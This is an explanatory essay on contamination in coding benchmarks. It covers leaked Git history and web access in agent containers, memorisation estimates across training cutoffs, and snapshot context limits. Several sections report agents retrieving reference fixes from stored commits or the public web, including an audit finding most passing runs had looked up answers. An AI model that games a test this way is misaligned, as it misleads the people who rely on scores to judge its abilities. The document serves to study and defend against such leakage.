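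Tasks from the same project make the problem worse, since a model that solves one is more likely to solve another. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks from each of ten projects, and the correlation between results within a project is 0.1. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 100 tasks then give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval grows to 13.5 points either way. Spreading the tasks over more projects would help, but the builder would have to set up more test environments.

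Comparing two models on the same tasks can be more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks and the other solves 60. If the second solves all the tasks the first solves and ten more, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If the second instead solves 20 tasks that the first fails, and fails ten that the first solves, the difference is still ten points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time. Live benchmarks should therefore publish the result for each task as well as the total.

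## What if the model can read the repository's history while it works?

Even with new tasks and a correct snapshot, a model may still be able to retrieve leaked information while it works. In issue repair, the agent usually works in a container, which packages the project with the software it needs. If the container includes the project's Git history, the agent can read that too, and it may include commits made years after the task.

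### How a correct rollback can leave the answer behind

Restoring an old commit changes the visible files but keeps the repository's store of commits, so that a developer can return to the newest version. In the library project, an agent that has to write `fines.py` should start from the second commit, where its folder shows only `dates.py` and `loans.py`. But if the builder copied the whole repository, the store still contains the third commit, with the finished `fines.py`, and the fifth, with the test of the ten-day fine. The agent can then read the finished code instead of relying on hints from callers or tests.

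A builder can easily miss later commits left in the repository, since the visible files pass every check. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found this problem in the containers of SWE-bench-Multilingual, a set of issue-repair tasks in languages other than Python. The code that built the containers removed later commits only from Python projects. In the others, it removed the link to the online copy, but the local repository still contained the reference fixes.

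### Scores before and after cleanup

Zheng, Han and colleagues ran eight models on the 300 Multilingual tasks, first with the full history and then with everything after the base commit, where the agent starts, removed. They used the same harness, the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results, both times. They also blocked network access except to the models, so the agents couldn't look up fixes online.

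No model scored higher after the cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points (24 tasks), Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 points (15 tasks) and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0 points (6 tasks). If the cleanup made no difference, all eight scores would fall only about once in 256 trials, ignoring ties. The smaller falls are much less certain individually, because each model had only one run per condition. If ordinary variation changed the results of 30 tasks between two runs, a net difference of six or more tasks would occur about 36% of the time.

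*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a study by researchers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, measures small differences better because it has five runs per task. The researchers used all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench-Pro and kept internet access off throughout. They compared the public containers with cleaned copies that had the same files but only one branch, ending at the base commit:

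| Model | Public containers | Cleaned containers | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |

In the main comparison of 13 models, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 changed by more than about 1.1 points. The researchers attribute the smaller changes to normal variation between runs. Their summary gives 6.9 points as the largest effect, but this leaves out their separate test of four Qwen models, in which Qwen3-Coder Next lost more than twice as much.

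The cleanup also changed the models' ranking. Opus 4.6 led the older Opus 4.5 by 2.9 points in the public containers and trailed it by 3.1 in the cleaned ones. Qwen3-Coder Next scored slightly above Opus 4.6 before the cleanup and below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, after it. Its score after the cleanup was close to the 44.3% its developer had published.

The researchers counted successful runs in which the agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. They made up 4.7% of the benchmark for Opus 4.6, 4.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. These counts are minimums, because an agent can also learn the fix from a neighbouring commit or a commit message. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3.3 points. Ignoring chance variation, the model must have been able to solve more than a third of the tasks in its 5.3% without seeing the fix.

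The trajectory study also reports scores between 79% and 80% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but only in the public containers, so it is unclear how much of those scores came from stored history. Absolute scores on SWE-Bench-Pro call for caution anyway, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests require details missing from the task description.

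How much an agent benefits from the repository's history depends partly on its instructions. When the AWS researchers told the four Qwen models to consult the history before editing, all four scored higher in the public containers. Qwen3.6 27B rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without the instruction, it scored 49.7% in the cleaned containers. Some of the gain may be legitimate, because the instruction also led the models to older commits. Testing the same instruction in the cleaned containers would measure how much.

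### Cursor's audit of history and web access

Many coding agents can also search the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor had a potential conflict of interest because the audit included its own model, although the results were unfavorable to Composer.

An AI auditor read the records of 731 SWE-Bench-Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without seeing which runs had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. Among all the runs, 57% had found it on the public web and 9% in the stored history. Cursor then tested the models in a stricter harness, with the old history removed and web access limited to approved package-download sites. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer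 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

These falls can't be attributed to the loss of history alone, because Cursor restricted history and web access at the same time, and agents had used the web far more often. Even if every run that took the fix from history had failed without it, this would explain at most 9 of the 14 points Opus 4.8 lost. If Cursor had restricted only history, some of those agents might have found the same fix online. Limiting web access also removes legitimate help, such as documentation. To separate the effects, Cursor would have to test each restriction alone as well as both together.

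Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of tasks, and by the auditor's count it retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points, though, so if the auditor was right, the model could have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. The share of runs in which an agent looked up the answer is therefore a poor estimate of how much its score is inflated.

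### Why Opus 4.6 lost 7 points in one test and under 1 in another

Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point in Cursor's test on SWE-Bench-Pro, compared with 6.87 points in the trajectory study. The smaller loss is surprising because Cursor blocked access to the web as well as to the repository's history.

Differences between the container images, the stored templates from which containers start, may explain part of this. Jain notes that Cursor's images predated a change by SWE-bench's maintainers that removes later commits. Opus 4.8 found fixes in the stored history, so at least some of the images contained them. But if Cursor's images kept later history for fewer tasks than the public containers in the AWS study, Opus 4.6 would have had less to find.

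The harness is another likely cause. The AWS team designed its harness to encourage models to gather evidence with tools instead of reasoning at length, and an agent that explores more is more likely to come across the history. In Cursor's own tests, attempts to retrieve the answer also increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

A third set of results shows how large harness effects can be. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, hid the history and blocked GitHub. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in its harness, six points above the model's cleaned score in the AWS study, while GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, six points below its cleaned score. The difference for Opus 4.6 is about as large as the leak the AWS researchers measured, although some of it could be remaining leakage, since CAIS blocked only GitHub's addresses.

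Running Opus 4.6 in both Cursor's and AWS's harnesses with the same images would show which explanation is right. Without that test, a benchmark builder can't subtract the drop measured in one harness from a score obtained in another.

### Defences and their costs

Builders have several ways to stop an agent from retrieving the fix:

| Defence | What the agent keeps | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
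| Fresh repository with a single commit | The project's files at the base commit | The agent loses the older history that the developer had |
| Removal of everything later than the base commit | The files and the older history | The builder has to find every branch, tag and leftover commit |
| Ban on certain history commands | The files and whatever the remaining commands can reach | Later commits are still in the container |
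| Restricted network access | Approved sites, or none | The agent can't read documentation or open links in the issue |

A single-commit repository is the simplest of these to check, because it has no earlier or later commits. Cursor and CAIS both use one, and restore the original history only when they score the result. Until then, CAIS keeps the original history in a hidden part of the same container. CAIS warns that its fixes may be incomplete, because more powerful models may find other ways to game the test.

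Removing only the later commits is more realistic but harder to do correctly. Superconductor, a company that runs coding agents, keeps the benchmark branch and the history up to the base commit, and deletes all other branches and leftover commits. It keeps the older history so the task still resembles real engineering work.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a similar rule that removes all history after the original GitHub issue. If a builder applies such a rule by commit date, a fix dated before the issue could survive. The builder can avoid this by following parent links back from the base commit and keeping only that commit and its ancestors, and this protection, like the parent snapshot, remains effective over time.

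*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead disables two commands that can display later commits. If an agent's software doesn't allow this, the researchers search each run's record afterwards and count a successful run as failed if it used either command. But an agent may reach the same commits in other ways, and a run that used the commands only to read older history also fails.

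The same researchers block web access, and acknowledge that the agent then can't open the links or images that some issues contain. They consider the risk of leakage more serious. The restriction inevitably blocks some older material too, because a builder can't restore the live web to its state on a past date the way they can cut a repository's history at an exact commit.

Even with both routes closed, the agent's environment can still contain information from after the task's date. Jain describes a 2019 task in which an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a program for processing data. The copy installed in the container was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the issue and went looking for the solution. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes another case, in an early version of its researchers'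 own harness. The agent could read a folder intended for the scoring program, which contained the developer's fix for a bug in the programming language PHP, and its edits were identical to that fix. The researchers recommend keeping such files out of the agent's container.

### When history belongs to the task

Developers often read old commits, for instance to learn why code exists or how a colleague fixed a similar bug, so an agent that does the same isn't necessarily cheating. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* gives an example from bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report described the problem as a return of an earlier one, so the agent looked up the earlier fix in the history. That commit contained the same kind of change the new bug needed, and the agent followed it almost line for line.

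The researchers treat reading an earlier fix as leakage, while accepting that a developer would have done the same. But if the earlier fix predates the base commit, the developer had it too, and removing it makes the task harder than the original work. Reading the later fix is different because it didn't exist when the developer began. For a benchmark that recreates past work, excluding only the history after the base commit is therefore better than excluding all of it.

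In *SWE-Time*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction in a benchmark with two tasks. In the first, Backward, the agent receives a report of a regression (a fault in something that used to work) and must identify the commit that introduced it. It can read old versions, compare them and run its own tests. The history ends just after the report, so the later fix is absent, and the researchers delete any text in the report that identifies the commit responsible. They also block outside sources and check that the first commit after the cutoff is inaccessible.

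The task has 631 cases from 49 repositories. In each case, a developer had already identified the commit that introduced the fault, and the researchers confirmed that the fault was present in that commit but absent from its parent. One case, from the app-building toolkit Flutter, has 43,902 commits to search.

This task depends heavily on past code, and it would be impossible in a repository with a single commit. On a set of 300 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 identified the right commit 62.0% of the time with the full permitted history. When Xiao and colleagues removed the old code but kept the list of commits with their dates, authors and messages, the model succeeded only 28.0% of the time. The list still helped considerably, since always choosing the latest commit worked in only 0.7% of cases.

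The second task, Forward, gives the agent an issue and the project's files from before the change, but no history. The agent must predict which of the project's automatic checks the change will trigger. The answer depends on which files the change is likely to affect and on the rules for running the checks, and the agent can work out both from what it is given. Opus 4.8 predicted the complete set of checks correctly in 62.7% of the 1,030 cases.

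SWE-Time shows that past commits matter for tracing a regression, but they may help much less with ordinary issue repair. A benchmark builder could measure this by comparing scores on a single-commit repository with scores on one whose history ends at the base commit. If the scores are the same, the single-commit repository is the simpler defence and doesn't lower performance on those tasks.

Web access is appropriate if the benchmark is meant to measure how well agents use search and other tools. It is a problem if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can fix an old public bug, because the model may find the published fix. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers tasks from private repositories, where agents can use their normal tools without finding a public copy of the answer. The benchmark builder still has to remove later commits from the private repository.

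## Does a lower score after the cutoff show how much was memorised?

A fall in a model's scores on tasks from after its training cutoff does not reliably show how much it memorised. The fall can have other causes, and a model can have trained on the answers without its scores falling at the cutoff. Researchers often treat any fall as the amount that memorisation had added, because a model that has memorised answers to older tasks should do worse on tasks from after its cutoff. The comparison is also easy to make, since it needs only dated tasks and a score for each.

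### What else can lower the later score

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to *InteractBench*, a set of 322 contest problems in which a program has to request its input piece by piece. They averaged the pass@1 of six models over all problems released in a given year or later, then moved the starting year forward. A sudden drop would have suggested that the models had memorised problems from one period, but the averages changed only gradually. This check could easily miss a modest effect, because neighbouring averages share most of their problems and a cutoff usually falls in the middle of a year.

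A lower score after the cutoff does not by itself show how much was memorised, because the newer tasks may also be harder or of a different kind. Scores can also be higher after the cutoff, as in JavaVulBench. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on a sample of 200 methods and 0.528 on those linked to flaws published after its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored higher on the newer flaws (0.480 against 0.444), while DeepSeek-v3 scored slightly lower (0.286 against 0.302). Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older flaws are harder to detect.

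Newer code may also use library versions released after the model was trained. Suppose a project switches to a new release of a date package that renames a function. A model trained before the release will use the old name and fail the test. This lowers its score even if its training data contained none of the answers to earlier tasks.

A model's training data covers the tools and conventions in use before its cutoff, which become more outdated with each month after it. Coverage of the last months before the cutoff may also be thin, because crawlers have had little time to collect what people wrote about them. Knowledge of tools and conventions is legitimate, since a programmer working at the time would also have had it. But it fades at around the same time as memorisation stops, so the two effects look alike in the scores.

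### A fall that memorisation cannot explain

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested the comparison of earlier and later scores on data where it should have found no sign of memorisation. They used forecasting questions, which ask for the probability of an event. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

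Each forecast's score was the squared error of a crowd's forecast minus the squared error of the model's. Squared error runs from 0 to 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Four of the five models scored significantly higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the usual check would have concluded that all four had leakage.

The models' question sets covered periods of different lengths, because each set began after that model's own cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on questions covering the same short period, from March 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's difference went from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the fall in score therefore depended mainly on how much time the questions covered.

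The result depends on the published cutoffs being correct. Fading knowledge may not explain the whole fall, since the later questions may have left less room to improve on the crowd's forecasts. The effect sizes don't carry over to code, because forecasting relies much more on current events. But a coding benchmark that covers several years has the same problem in principle.

### Why more scores do not settle it

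Zhang and Stadie also proved that no quantity of scores can separate leakage from legitimate knowledge without further assumptions. Let S be a model's score on tasks from before its cutoff, H the score it would have had without leaked answers, and B the inflation:

S = H + B

The benchmark measures only a model's total score on the earlier tasks, not how much of that score came from leaked answers. If a model solves 62% of those tasks, leaked answers could account for anywhere from 0 to 62 of those percentage points. Adding tasks makes the 62% more precise but doesn't narrow this range. The later tasks show what the model can do without leaked answers, but only for that later period.

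The extremes of the range are implausible. If the model solves 50% of the later tasks, few people would believe that it could have solved none of the earlier ones without leakage. But any narrower range depends on an assumption about how performance without leakage changes over time. The usual comparison makes the very strong assumption that H would also have been 50% in the earlier period, and so attributes the whole 12-point difference to leakage.

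The theorem also applies when the score is the same before and after the cutoff. If the newer tasks are easier, a model can score 50% in both periods even though leaked answers raised its earlier score from 40%.

### Measuring the jump at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to estimate leakage with weaker assumptions. One looks for a sudden change at a known cutoff:

J = (score just before the cutoff) − (score just after the cutoff)

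Measuring leakage by the drop at the cutoff assumes that a model's score without memorisation would change gradually with the date of the task, while memorisation stops at the cutoff. Suppose a model's score falls gradually from 67% to 57% over the two years before its cutoff, drops to 51% at the cutoff, and then continues to fall gradually. Under this assumption, only the 6-point drop at the cutoff counts as leakage.

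This estimate applies only to tasks from around the cutoff. Older tasks may have leaked more, because copies of their solutions have had longer to spread. To estimate the average inflation over all earlier tasks, a researcher has to extend the trend after the cutoff backwards and assume that it would have held.

Zhang and Stadie tested the method on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. At the artificial cutoff, the score of the copy that had seen the outcomes dropped by 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the other. The method therefore detected the leak at the right date. But the true gain from seeing the outcomes averaged only 0.024 per question before the cutoff, less than half the measured drop. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also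 became too inclined to answer "no", which lowered its score on later questions and enlarged the drop. They therefore treat a drop as evidence of contamination but advise against subtracting it from a score.

### Subtracting the fall of a clean model

The other method uses a second model, the control, which can't have seen the answer to any of the tasks. Its score may still fall because the later tasks are harder or use newer libraries. Any additional fall in the target model's score counts as leakage:

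B = (target's fall) − (control's fall)

Here is an invented example with code-completion tasks:

| | Tasks from before the target's cutoff | Tasks from after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| Clean control | 48% | 43% | 5 points |

B is 12 − 5 = 7 points, so the target's adjusted score on the earlier tasks is 62 − 7 = 55%. The control can be weaker overall, as it is here, because the calculation uses only the two falls in score. B is less precise than any of the four scores. With 400 tasks in each period and independent results, its 95% interval would be about 10 points either way.

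The 7 points understate the share of tasks that the model memorised, because it would have solved some of those anyway. In Zhang and Stadie's formula, leakage raises the expected score by w × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model would solve a task without recall and w is the probability that it reproduces a memorised solution. If the score without recall is 55% and the inflation is 7 points, w is about 16%. If the score without recall is 90%, the same w adds only 1.6 points.

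Score inflation also depends on how many copies of a task are in the training data. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had inserted test questions into a model's training data a known number of times. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. These were general-knowledge and reasoning questions, so the figures for code may differ. But two benchmarks with the same share of exposed tasks could still have their scores inflated by very different amounts.

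### How the two methods fail

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Honest performance changes gradually at the cutoff | The benchmark switches to a different kind of task in the same month | Too high or too low |
| Jump | Memorisation stops sharply at the stated date | The stated cutoff is uncertain, or the last months before it are thin in the training data | Usually too low |
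| Control | The control saw none of the answers | It memorised some of the earlier tasks | Too low |
| Control | Its honest fall matches the target's | It is too weak or too outdated to lose much | Too high |
| Control | Its honest fall matches the target's | It loses more than the target would have lost | Too low |

A weak control can create apparent leakage. In one of Zhang and Stadie's forecasting tests, the leakage estimate for a Qwen model was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero, but the gap between them shows that the estimate can depend heavily on the choice of control.

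For code, a suitable control model is hard to find. Its training cutoff must come before the earliest task, so it will usually be an old model. An old model never learned the library versions used in the earlier period, so its score will fall too little when projects move to newer ones, which will make B too large.

A result of zero is also limited evidence that nothing leaked. In the forecasting tests with a matched control, the smallest leakage the researchers could expect to detect was between 0.046 and 0.098, depending on the model, so they could easily have missed smaller leaks.

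### The jump on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems with release dates. Earlier studies had reported lower scores on problems released after the cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie used LiveCodeBench to check whether the jump method would detect leakage where they expected some. They took the published results for up to 1,055 problems released between May 2023 and April 2025.

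The analysis compared each model's average pass@1 in the 160 days before a date with its average in the 160 days after. It then subtracted the corresponding fall in a group of models with 2025 cutoffs. Those models could have trained on problems from both sides of the date, so their fall could be used to correct for changes in difficulty.

The estimated jump was 0.090 for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 0.095 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff, meaning that each model's score fell about 9 percentage points more than the comparison models' scores. No estimate was significant at the five other dates tested for each model. GPT-4o's estimates at those dates were all slightly negative. Claude's highest was 0.128, at December 2024, but it was very imprecise because the period extended beyond the end of the data.

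GPT-4o's result is firmer than Claude's. It stayed between 0.084 and 0.100 when the researchers varied the length of the period, although it was significant only for periods of at least 160 days on each side. It also barely changed when they compared problems of the same difficulty, whereas Claude's fell to 0.079, with an interval that just included zero. Since each estimate uses averages over almost 11 months, a gradual change that affected one model more than the comparison group could account for part of either result.

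The researchers then ran four newer models with 2024 cutoffs. GPT-5-Mini and Kimi-K2-0905 showed almost no jump. DeepSeek-V3-0324's jump was 0.051 and not significant, and its estimates were larger at dates before its cutoff. GPT-5's was −0.119, which was significant but meant that it did relatively better on later problems. Memorising earlier problems can't cause that, so the comparison models must have been unsuitable for GPT-5.

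The 9 points for GPT-4o can't be used to correct its whole LiveCodeBench score. Zhang and Stadie tried to estimate the total inflation by comparing GPT-4o with an older version of GPT-4, whose cutoff came before all the problems. They got 14.5 to 16.8 points, but the older model's scores followed a very different pattern over time, which suggests that it was too weak a control. When they extended GPT-4o's later trend backwards instead, their estimates ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve and the period they used.

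### Rewritten questions can hide exposure

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, showed that the wording of a task can determine whether a fall in scores appears after the cutoff. They had a language model, o4-mini, rewrite the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems released between May 2023 and March 2024 so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had shown a clear fall after their cutoffs on the original problems, but it was no longer visible on the rewritten ones.

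The models' training data was the same in both cases, so it may still have included the original problems even if scores on the rewritten ones stay level across the cutoff. Rewriting may have made the problems harder to recognise, so that the models gained little from having seen the solutions. It may also have changed the difficulty of some problems more than others.

The researchers found the same contrast with scientific papers. On 1,643 questions that o4-mini wrote from mathematics and physics papers, eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher after their cutoffs than before. On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, three of those models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after their cutoffs. The rise on the first set suggests the newer questions were somewhat easier. Zhang and colleagues mention a growing number of simple papers as a possible reason.

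Researchers tested whether rewriting makes material harder to recognise. They chose OLMo2-7B-Instruct because its developers publish its training data, and selected 40 papers that it had trained on. For each paper, they created one question with missing words and one rewritten question. They then estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked as the most influential for 31 of the 40 missing-word questions (77.5%) and 7 of the 40 rewritten ones (17.5%).

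The sample is small, but a difference of 31 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and no code. The ranking also only estimates influence and does not show that the model recalled the paper.

### What this implies for repository completion

Code completion resembles the missing-word questions because the prompt contains the developer's own code and the target is the next piece of the same public text. If the result carries over to code, a model that trained on the file should recall the target fairly easily and score well on exact match. Its score should then fall more visibly after the cutoff than it would on tasks with newly written descriptions, such as those in HumanEvo. This is an inference from results on papers and contest problems, since neither study tested repository completion.

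Flat scores across the cutoff on completion tasks would therefore be somewhat better evidence of little memorisation than flat scores on rewritten tasks. A drop would still be ambiguous, because completion also depends on knowing current libraries.

Comparisons on repository code have so far given mixed results. Feng and colleagues found small differences between older and newer functions, while Liang and colleagues found a larger fall when models had to name the file that a fix changed. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) asked seven models to complete Python classes from an outline, without any other project files. Half of the 400 classes came from CodeSearchNet, a widely used training collection from 2019, and half from repositories created after March 2025. Six models showed no significant difference between the two halves, and the seventh, GPT-OSS,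 did slightly better on the newer classes.

This is evidence against a large benefit from memorisation, but the two halves may not be comparable. The newer classes averaged 188 lines and the older ones 74. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in length, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the groups equivalent. They also can't confirm that the models trained on CodeSearchNet. Even if the models did, the dataset contains separate functions, so it may not have exposed them to the complete classes.

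Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, sorted issue-repair tasks by likely exposure instead of by date. They flagged a task if the model showed signs of having trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's files at the cutoff. Removing the flagged tasks left 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for most of the leading systems. All ten leading systems scored lower on the remaining tasks, by 5% to 12% of their original scores.

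Part of this fall comes from difficulty. Tasks that take a programmer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the 174 remaining tasks. The counts that Wu and colleagues publish for each level of difficulty make it possible to correct for this by giving each level its original weight:

| System | All 500 tasks | 174 remaining tasks | 174 tasks, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
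| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |

The correction reduces the fall from 4.1 points to 1.2 for the first system and from 8.3 to 5.3 for the second. Wu and colleagues emphasise falls of more than 20% on the one-to-four-hour tasks, but only 25 of those tasks remain. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of the original 42 and 6 of the remaining 25, so solving two more of the 25 would almost eliminate the difference.

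The rest of the drop in score may not be due to memorisation either. Most of the remaining tasks are ones whose fixes developers had replaced by the cutoff, and code that needed further changes may be harder to repair. Some models may also have trained on older copies of the code that still contained the fixes, in which case the comparison would understate the leakage.

A more informative test would use two models from the same developer, with cutoffs a year apart, and completion tasks from the same projects before, during and after that year. Each task would come with its parent snapshot, so neither model would see later files. Only the newer model could have memorised targets from the year between the cutoffs. If it did, its lead over the older model should rise suddenly at the older model's cutoff and drop suddenly at the newer model's, whereas fading knowledge should change the lead gradually.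 Repeating some of the tasks with current library documentation in the context would show how much of any fall in score comes from unfamiliar library versions.

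## What does a clean temporal split leave unmeasured?

Even without leakage, a benchmark score measures only how well a model does on the files and projects the builder chose, under the builder's scoring rule. Long Code Arena, for example, tests only single lines in newly added files. But programmers who use completion tools usually have uncommitted work on their screens, often edit old files, and accept any code that works.

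### Work missing from the parent snapshot

Between two commits, a developer may write several files, change existing functions and try out ideas. The parent snapshot contains none of this work, so the model is often given less context than the developer had when she wrote the target.

Long Code Arena's "committed" lines, which use something from another file created in the same commit, show part of this gap. They make up 5,262 of the 32,803 target lines (16%). Git records only the finished commit, so it doesn't show whether the developer wrote the other file before or after the target. Adding the commit's other files to the context would therefore restore code the developer already had in some cases and leak code written later in others.

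When Bogomolov and colleagues gave CodeLlama-7B the project's nearby files, it scored higher on these "committed" lines than on "inproject" lines in three of the four size classes. In the huge class, for example, the exact-match rates were 54% and 43%. The missing files may still matter, because the two groups contain different lines. Some "committed" lines may be easy because an import at the top of the file already contains the function's name. To measure how the omission affects scores, a builder would have to test the same lines with and without the commit's other new files.

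Commits also don't record which files a programmer had open, although most completion tools use recently opened files as context. As a substitute, Ustalov and colleagues gave their competition a list of the other files that the same commit changed. In the public Python round, a simple method based on this list scored 0.517 on chrF, compared with 0.513 for a random file from the project. In Kotlin, the scores were 0.635 and 0.627. The list also leaks some future information, since a developer halfway through a change may not yet know which other files she will edit.

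### When the snapshot shows an old function

An outdated function in the snapshot can mislead the model, whereas a missing one leaves it to guess. Suppose the commit that adds `fines.py` to the library project also changes `days_late` to require the return date as well as the due date. The original line calls `days_late(due, returned)`, but the parent snapshot still has `days_late(due)`. A model that follows the snapshot gets the line wrong. Long Code Arena would label this line "inproject" because the snapshot does contain `days_late`, so a reader couldn't detect the problem from the label.

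Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested how readily models follow outdated functions. They took 17 functions from five Python projects (Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich) whose arguments had changed in a commit. For each, they set a short task in which the model had to call the function. They showed the model the version from the parent commit, the version from the commit itself, both versions, or neither, without saying which was current. A program then checked the form of the call without running it:

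| Version shown | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: correct calls | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: outdated calls | GPT-4.1 mini: correct calls | GPT-4.1 mini: outdated calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Outdated | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With neither version in the context, the models mostly wrote calls that matched neither. With only the outdated version, they usually copied its arguments. In 22 of the 28 outdated calls, the model left out an argument that the new version required. With both versions, Qwen made four outdated calls and GPT-4.1 mini made five, whichever version came first.

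The effect is too large to be chance, but 17 functions are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for Qwen's rate of outdated calls runs from 66% to 97%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 53% to 90%. Weng and colleagues had dropped two functions because Qwen failed on them even with the current version. With these included, Qwen made outdated calls on 15 of 19. The prompts told the models to use the snippets, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound.

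Both models are small and old by now, but a more capable model would have the same difficulty, because nothing in the parent snapshot shows that the function is about to change. Unless the lines above the target reveal the change, the model most likely to write the new call is one that memorised the later code in training. Such targets therefore reward the memorisation that the date filter is meant to exclude.

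Weng and colleagues did not estimate how often this happens in benchmarks. A builder can check for it by comparing two versions of each function that a target calls, one from the parent snapshot and one from after the commit. If the arguments differ, the builder can drop the target.

### One large commit or five small ones

How much work the parent snapshot hides depends on how often developers commit. The library project's developer made five commits with one file each. Suppose she had instead worked on a branch, and the project had squashed the branch into a single commit when merging it. All five files would then have the same parent snapshot, which contains none of them:

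| File with the target | Library files in the context after five small commits | Library files in the context after one large commit |
|---|---|---|
| `dates.py` | 0 | 0 |
| `loans.py` | 1 | 0 |
| `fines.py` | 2 | 0 |
| `reminders.py` | 3 | 0 |
| `test_fines.py` | 4 | 0 |

The finished code is identical in both cases, but with the large commit, a model has to complete `fines.py` without seeing the daily rate or the function that counts the days, and `test_fines.py` without seeing the code it tests. In general, if a developer adds n files one at a time, their contexts include a total of n(n − 1)/2 earlier files from the set, compared with none if she adds them all at once.

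Developers differ in how they divide their work into commits. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) uses 800 series of two to eight consecutive commits, each series by a single author, from ten popular Python projects. About 60% of the commits changed at least two files. The researchers squashed each series into one change and asked coding agents to divide it again. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.46 for agreement with the developers' own division, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Some of the disagreement comes from the agent's mistakes, but Lin and colleagues emphasise that reasonable developers would also divide the same change differently. A benchmark's context therefore depends partly on personal habit and on each project's merging rules.

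Coding agents may be making commits larger. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared commits in 1,226 established GitHub repositories between June 2025 and August 2026. The median commit changed 60 lines if it was signed by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 21 if it showed no sign of AI use. If commits that add new files follow the same pattern, a benchmark built from recent history will hide more unfinished work than an older one built the same way.

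Researchers could also use the 800 series to measure how much this matters for completion. They could choose a target from a later commit in each series and test a model on it twice, once with the snapshot from just before that commit and once with the snapshot from before the whole series.

### Which programming the tasks represent

Long Code Arena's filters favour large, long-lived projects with several contributors. The benchmark also accepts only the MIT, Apache and BSD licences, which excludes GPL projects such as Git and the Linux kernel. The completion scores are therefore weak evidence about a company's private code, a scientist's one-off script, a project in its first month, or any language other than Python.

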